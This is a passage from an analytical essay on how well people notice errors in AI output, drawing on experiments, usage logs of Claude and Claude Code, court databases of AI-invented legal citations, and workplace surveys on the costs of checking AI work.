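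Before the test, participants had predicted a score of 16.0 on average, so taking it made them slightly more optimistic. Their average confidence was 82% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones. For most participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

Part of the overestimate probably came from misjudging ChatGPT. After the test, participants thought it would have solved about 17 of the problems alone, but the results imply that it solved between 13 and 14. People also overestimate their scores without AI, however. Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had taken the test unaided in an earlier study, and estimated that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with AI. According to PsyPost, they ran a second experiment with 452 people,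 in which they offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group working without AI. The AI group still overestimated their scores.

A person in this position would submit 20 answers with seven errors but expect between three and four. Someone who misjudges the finished work by that much may also rate the assistant too highly, even if they noticed and corrected some of its mistakes.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took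 19% longer when AI was allowed.

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers would believe they took 80 minutes with it but would actually take 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even the low end contradicts the programmers' belief that AI sped them up. The experiment measured speed rather than errors, but it shows that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on their own familiar work, even after doing it both with and without AI.

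The slowdown measured in early 2025 is out of date. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both intervals include no change. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. Programmers who kept believing that AI saved them 20% of their time would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and perhaps roughly right a few months later, but only because the tool had changed.

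METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, and they may have been more cautious because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR thinks this made their estimates more accurate, but acknowledges they may have overcorrected or had different work. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two measures. METR could inspect the published output of two of these respondents, and judged that both had overstated the increase.

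People may also be poor judges of how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%, and the study found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. Workers who say they use an assistant only when they need it may therefore underestimate how often they rely on it.

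### Paying people to be right and showing them their mistakes

An intervention that only makes people more suspicious can do more harm than good. If 95 of 100 answers are right and a warning makes people reject an extra tenth of both right and wrong answers, they reject 9.5 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones on average. To bring behaviour closer to the true error rate, an intervention has to make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

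In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The rest received no payment for accuracy and no feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20% | 42% |
| Right advice rejected | 12% | 8% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |
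| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was set to be right | 69% | 81% |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

Participants with payment and feedback rejected twice as much wrong advice as participants without them, and slightly less correct advice. They still accepted 58% of the wrong advice. Participants had only seven puzzles, one of them without the chatbot, so the average participant probably saw one or two wrong answers from it and had few chances to learn from the feedback.

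Payment and feedback also raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on the puzzle that participants did alone. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from trying harder, which would help people notice errors, rather than from a better idea of how often the chatbot was wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Fernandes and colleagues' bonus did not eliminate overestimation, which hints that feedback matters more, but they paid people to estimate their scores accurately, not to find errors.

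A twenty-cent payment also doesn't reproduce the stakes of real work. The doctors' patients were fictional, and nobody acted on the consultants' advice. Higher stakes might make people check more, but people can correct only the errors they are able to recognise. Workers also seldom get immediate feedback. To provide it, an employer would have to review a sample of finished work, including drafts that nobody had questioned.

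### Working against the clock

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 others unlimited time. Participants followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They followed right advice less often with the limit (67%) than without it (80%), but chance could explain why this drop was larger than the one for wrong advice. The time limit therefore made people no better at choosing which advice to follow, and possibly worse.

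The time limit did affect what happened after people rejected an answer. Across the three experiments, participants who received wrong advice followed it 73% of the time, replaced it with the right answer 20% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7% of the time. Under time pressure, they replaced it with the right answer only 6% of the time and with another wrong answer 14% of the time. Busy workers may therefore be unable to fix a draft even when they correctly suspect it is wrong.

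But when the AI was right, it helped people in a hurry the most. Under the time limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right, compared with 33% for people working without it. Banning AI from urgent work would prevent some errors but might cause many others. Giving staff enough time to check the few outputs that matter most would avoid that trade-off.

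### Expertise and training

Faulty AI output misled many of the consultants and doctors even though they were working in their own professions. Expertise may still reduce the damage. In Shaw and Nave's combined data, participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were more likely to correct wrong advice than to follow it, as were those who enjoyed demanding thought. People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow wrong advice. These are correlations, and a reasoning test measures general ability rather than knowledge of a profession.

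In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study, consultants with less time at the company were 12 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand. That difference is averaged over consultants with and without AI, so it shows that experience helped with the task, but not that it protected people from GPT-4's errors. To test whether it did, a study would need to compare how much the same faulty output lowers the accuracy of experienced and inexperienced staff.

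Training has had mixed results. Consultants who were taught about writing prompts did worse than those who had GPT-4 but no training, although chance could explain the difference (p = .08). The trained consultants also finished sooner. The training may have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4's answers, when this task required them to read the interview notes.

The doctors' training covered critical evaluation, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the training. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores on logic problems slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21.

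These results don't rule out that training could help if it used a worker's own tasks. Staff could review past drafts with known errors, decide which drafts to accept, and then see which errors they missed. This would be closer to Shaw and Nave's feedback than a general course on AI is.

### Highlighting passages that may be wrong

A tool can also direct people to the parts of a text most likely to need attention. Researchers at Accenture, a consulting firm, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this with 140 Accenture research staff. The staff used ChatGPT output to write executive summaries of company profiles, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

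*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment in which each participant had 70 hours to submit two summaries. One group saw output with correct passages, possible errors and omissions highlighted. A second group saw only possible errors and omissions highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting. Full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but made the task take longer. The researchers judged that highlighting only errors and omissions offered the best balance.

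MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that adding such friction can improve accuracy without significantly increasing how long the task takes. This finding is compatible with the delay from full highlighting if the finding refers to the lighter version. Chakraborty gives no detection rates or completion times, so his account supports the direction of the effects but not their size. He is also Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture developed the tool.

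Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty concludes that they continued to overestimate their ability to find errors. The answers don't establish that, because people can say they have become more aware without claiming to catch every error. But the answers suggest that highlighting can improve people's work without changing how they rate themselves. If so, a survey of self-rated awareness would not have detected the improvement.

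Highlighting can also lead workers to catch fewer errors if they stop reading the outputs that aren't highlighted. In the invented first month described earlier, the worker caught 8.4 of 20 errors. Suppose the worker now checks only highlighted outputs and recognises 90% of the errors in them. If the tool highlights 14 of the wrong outputs, the worker catches 12.6 errors. If it highlights only 8, the worker catches 7.2, fewer than before. The tool has to highlight at least 10 of the 20 for the worker to catch more errors than before, although checking fewer outputs would also save time.

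Highlighting omissions is especially valuable, but a tool will have difficulty finding them unless it can compare the draft with the source. A tool that highlights doubtful figures but not missing conditions could make a contract look more thoroughly checked than it is.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision to make people think. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which people evaluated AI advice more critically with the help of cognitive forcing functions, prompts for their own reasoning, and explanations that were easy to verify. In its own experiment, feedback on how they used AI led learners to hand over less of their thinking to the assistant.

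People who decide before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. A consultant who had already chosen a brand from the interviews and spreadsheet would have had a reason to question GPT-4's choice of a different one. But people may also stick with a wrong first answer and reject good advice. In Fernandes and colleagues' draft paper, 53 participants who used ChatGPT only to verify their own answers reportedly solved an average of 10.5 problems, compared with 13.0 among those who relied on it heavily. These figures may be wrong, because the published averages for the groups are inconsistent with the overall average. Participants also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who only verified their answers may have differed from the others in other ways.

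In office work, writing a complete first draft would take up most of the time that the assistant saves. A worker could instead write down one or two things to compare with the AI output, such as the expected range of a total or the three conditions that a contract summary must include. This takes little time, and a list of conditions would also reveal some omissions. None of these experiments tested this shorter method.

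It is also hard to tell from final answers alone whether such steps lead workers to check more. In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) propose an experiment that would record the checking directly. Participants would do a literature review with AI output containing fabricated citations and misleading conclusions, while system logs recorded what they verified. The researchers want to find out whether sceptical people still check when they are short of time or don't know how. So far they have published only the design.

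## Usage logs and records of errors that were not caught

Companies that run AI assistants have logs of how people treat AI output in ordinary use. These logs don't depend on what users remember or are willing to admit, but they cover only what happens inside the program. Courts, clients and colleagues can also provide evidence, because they sometimes find errors that the user missed.

### Checks that appear in a chat

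*The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports how often users showed signs of checking Claude's answers in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had an AI model read each conversation and record which of 11 desirable behaviours the user showed. Users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and noticed that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%.

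The 8.7% is far below the 70% of outputs that clinicians in Romania said they checked, but the two figures measure different things. The conversations were not limited to work, and many probably contained no fact worth checking. The log also does not record when a user opened a textbook or recognised a wrong date from memory. If users checked 60% of the other conversations in these ways, the true share checked would be about 63%.

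Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) draws on interviews that an AI conducted with 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. Of these, 51% described checking output against something outside the chat, such as source documents, tests or another person. Most interviewees were experienced users who had chosen to improve their skills, so the figure is a poor estimate for other users.

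The true share could also be lower than 8.7%, because the model that classified the conversations could have made mistakes. If users checked facts in only 4% of conversations, and the model mislabeled 5% of the others as containing a check, the measured share would have been almost the same.

Users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that users may think polished output needs no checking, may test it elsewhere, or may be doing work where accuracy matters less. Programmers can often discover an error by running the code, but a wrong figure in a report causes no visible failure. The published results combine code and documents, so they don't show whether people check reports less.

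Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they refined its first answer, and in 3.2% of those in which they didn't. Anthropic recommends refining answers, but this difference doesn't show that refining makes people more critical, because longer conversations also give users more chances to question Claude's reasoning.

Other events in a log are just as open to interpretation.

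| Event in the log | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User opens a cited source | The source was on the screen | Whether the user compared it with the claim |
| User questions an answer | The user had a doubt or wanted to know more | Whether the reply settled it correctly |
| User edits a draft | The text changed | Whether the edit fixed an error, changed the style or added a mistake |
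| User approves an action | The user let the AI go ahead | Whether the user read the request |
| No event | The user did nothing in this program | Whether the user checked elsewhere or from memory |

### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. The technology news site The Decoder reports that new users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

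According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they approve each step, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that experienced users still watch the agent at least some of the time. But they don't show how many errors those users missed, so the users' trust could be either well-founded or complacent.

There are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that some users may simply have changed the default settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who had bad experiences may also have quit before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

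In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate can't establish this, though it may be true. If 30 of 1,000 requested actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 and a user who rejects 30 at random both approve 97% of requests, but the second stops only about one harmful action.

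Users probably check plans more closely, which makes sense if rejecting one bad plan prevents many bad actions. But people also reject plans because they prefer another method or have changed their minds, so 39% is not an error rate.

Many users had also stopped seeing some or all of the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a broad class of commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic had a reason to stress the weakness of human review, because it published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace the user as the default reviewer on most of its subscription plans. Since users will make fewer decisions, future approval logs will contain less evidence about human checking.

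### Why courts find errors that offices miss

Logs of checking don't show which errors people missed, but court records show some of them. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026.

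One of the best-known examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the man's lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

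Opposing lawyers know the law and benefit from finding a mistake. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* points out that they also have a duty to check the law cited against them. It is easy to prove that a citation is fake, because anyone can look for the case, and the judge may then describe the problem in a public decision. A report written inside a company usually goes to readers who want the same outcome as its author and have no reason to record any mistakes they find.

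Courts also miss errors. Belanger (2025), in *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia case in which a judge sided with someone who seemingly relied on fake citations. An appeals court later vacated the order.

The errors that courts find are also likely to be the easier ones to detect, such as fake cases rather than missing precedents. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) cites a US appeals court's observation in February that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law, which Calvert considers hard to discover. If assistants now invent fewer cases but still misquote real ones, recorded errors could fall faster than actual errors.

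Finding out about an error does not always change a person's habits. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had already learned of one invented precedent and promised that it would not happen again. In Anthropic's interviews, however, half of the people who gave the 18 accounts of missing an error said they had changed how they work as a result, for example by making Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation.

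### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

The database has grown almost sixteenfold in under 18 months. The table's two 2025 counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the October 2026 count comes from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases in the database | Cases added per day since the previous count |
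|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Cases may be becoming less frequent. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reports five or six new cases a day for that month, which would have made the total roughly 770 by New Year. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, Charlotin must have added about 170 of the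 earlier cases after New Year.

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers at work. When Vaquill AI sorted the 1,492 US cases in October, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. More lawyers may have used AI, and courts may have become more alert to fake citations, so the rise doesn't show that AI became less accurate or that lawyers became less careful.

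To turn the 361 cases into an error rate, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and what share of the filings with invented material led to a decision in the database. The table shows the rates that would follow from hypothetical values for these two numbers, counting each case as one filing.

| AI-assisted filings | Every bad filing leads to a recorded case | One in 10 does | One in 100 does |
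|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 36% |
| 1 million | 0.036% | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| 10 million | 0.0036% | 0.036% | 0.36% |

The same 361 cases are therefore consistent with a rate anywhere from one bad filing in 28,000 to more than one in three. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", and he may well be right, but we can't tell from the count alone.

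Scientific papers allow a better estimate because researchers can check all the references in a large collection, whether or not anyone has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. That equals 0.13% of the references examined, or about one in 755. The true rate for 2025 should be higher, because the 111 million also include references from earlier years.

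This is roughly a rate of uncaught errors, since the references remained after the authors had done their own checks. It is not the error rate of an AI assistant, because it covers papers written with and without AI. Yin found that preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of these errors. A reviewer who wants to know whether an experiment worked has less reason to look up every reference than a lawyer who wants to win a case.

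### Losses that organisations report

Clients sometimes find errors in work they have paid for. Lockey and Gillespie report that the consulting firm Deloitte apologised in October 2025 and refunded part of its fee after a A$440,000 report for the Australian government was found to contain several AI-generated errors. *A major KPMG report on AI…* (Hale, June 2026) describes many hallucinations in a report by KPMG, another large consultancy.

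Outsiders could examine both reports because they were public, but many consultancy reports are never made public. The size of a refund is also a poor measure of the harm. The damage could have been far greater than the whole fee if the government had acted on a false finding, or close to zero if the errors affected only the footnotes.

In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 survey on organisations' use of AI, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence and 30% reported one from inaccuracy, the most common kind, according to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*. The August 2026 edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports which AI risks organisations are working to reduce, including inaccuracy. Those answers don't show whether harm has risen or fallen, because an organisation may take precautions either after a loss or to avoid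 one.

The 30% and the low harm ratings at Fraunhofer could both be accurate. If each worker has a one in 1,000 chance per year of passing on an AI error serious enough for the organisation to notice, an organisation with 360 such workers has a 30% chance of at least one such error in a year. Even so, 999 workers in 1,000 could truthfully say that they had caused none.

Senior staff may also be less likely to hear about smaller losses. Executives and senior managers made up 72% of the people who described their own use of AI in the 2026 survey. They would probably hear about a refund, but not about the hour an employee spent correcting a table. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of executives and senior managers had experienced AI-related strain, such as feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, compared with 47% of midlevel managers and staff without management roles. The list of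 strains also included stress and worries about career prospects, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of poor output alone.

### Costs for colleagues and the cost of checking

Lockey and Gillespie report that the researchers who surveyed US workers on workslop (poor AI output that reaches colleagues) estimated that it costs an organisation with 10,000 staff US$9 million a year in lost productivity. That is $900 a year per employee, or about $190 a month for each of the 40% who had received workslop in the past month.

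These problems can arise without any factual error. A ten-page memo may contain only true statements and still leave the reader to work out what to do. Graders who count false statements would find nothing wrong with it, and the sender might not notice a problem either.

The $9 million estimate includes the time recipients lost but doesn't subtract the time senders saved, so it is not the net cost of using AI. If the sender saved half an hour and the recipient lost two hours, the organisation lost an hour and a half, but the estimate counts two. It also leaves out all the AI-assisted work that caused no trouble. Some of the recipients would have spent time repairing poor work anyway if their colleagues had written it unaided.

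Senders may never learn of the time their colleagues lose. Many recipients saw the sender as less reliable, but they may not have said so. The sender may also have hidden their use of AI. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 61% of employees who used AI at work said they had avoided revealing it, and 55% had presented AI-generated material as their own. Recipients who don't know that AI wrote a document can't report its faults as AI errors.

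Checking output before sending it also takes time. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises work on this "verification burden" by Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Feigh points out that people usually know when something they are creating is good enough, but are less sure when to stop checking, because they don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Lijo's idealised worker can calculate when to stop, but only by knowing the error rate and how long errors take to find. A worker who doesn't know these may waste hours checking a correct draft or stop too early on a faulty one.

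Wilkins concludes that AI is "much more trouble than it's worth". Feigh explains why checking takes time, but doesn't show that it takes more time than AI saves. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. Time spent checking and fixing AI output could explain part of that gap, as could the price of AI tools or a failure to turn the time saved into extra income.

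The time spent preventing errors and the harm from uncaught errors need separate measurements. For example, one team might spend 40 hours a month checking AI drafts, and colleagues might lose 5 hours to the errors it misses. Another team might spend 5 hours checking, and colleagues might lose 60. The total would be 45 hours for the first team and 65 for the second. Members of both teams might say that incorrect output hardly ever does harm. This would be roughly true for the first team, but only because of its 40 hours of checking. The second team would be wrong, because its errors take up 60 hours of other people's time.

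### Does recorded harm show that workers rate harm too low?

Court cases and refunds prove that even professionals sometimes fail to catch serious errors in work they are responsible for. They don't show that most workers underestimate harm, because a case enters the record only if something went wrong and someone noticed.

A rough calculation for US lawyers shows how much this matters. The country has about 1.3 million lawyers, and Hicks cites a survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work. If one in 100 filings with invented material led to a case in the database, and each involved a different lawyer, the 361 cases from 2026 would imply about 36,000 lawyers, or just under 3%. The other 97% could correctly say they had not filed invented material. If only one in 1,000 such filings led to a case, the share would be 28%, and widespread confidence that AI errors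 do no harm would be much harder to defend.

The harm in each recorded case also varies widely. Among the US lawyers' cases for which Vaquill AI found a dollar figure above $1, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Some of these amounts include the other side's legal fees, but none measures the harm to the client from a lost case or a damaged reputation. Only 116 of the 587 cases led to a professional sanction. Even a lawyer who is right that such cases are rare may underestimate the damage that one could do.

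Workslop is a stronger reason to think workers' harm ratings are too low, because the harm falls on people other than the sender. But recipients probably overstate the harm. People notice AI use when the result is clumsy, whereas good AI-assisted work looks like any other good work, so recipients may overestimate how often AI output causes trouble.

An employer could avoid both kinds of selection by taking a random sample of the AI-assisted documents that staff sent out six months earlier. Experts would look for errors in each document, and the recipients would report how much time or money they had lost because of any errors. The employer could then compare the results with the senders' harm ratings.
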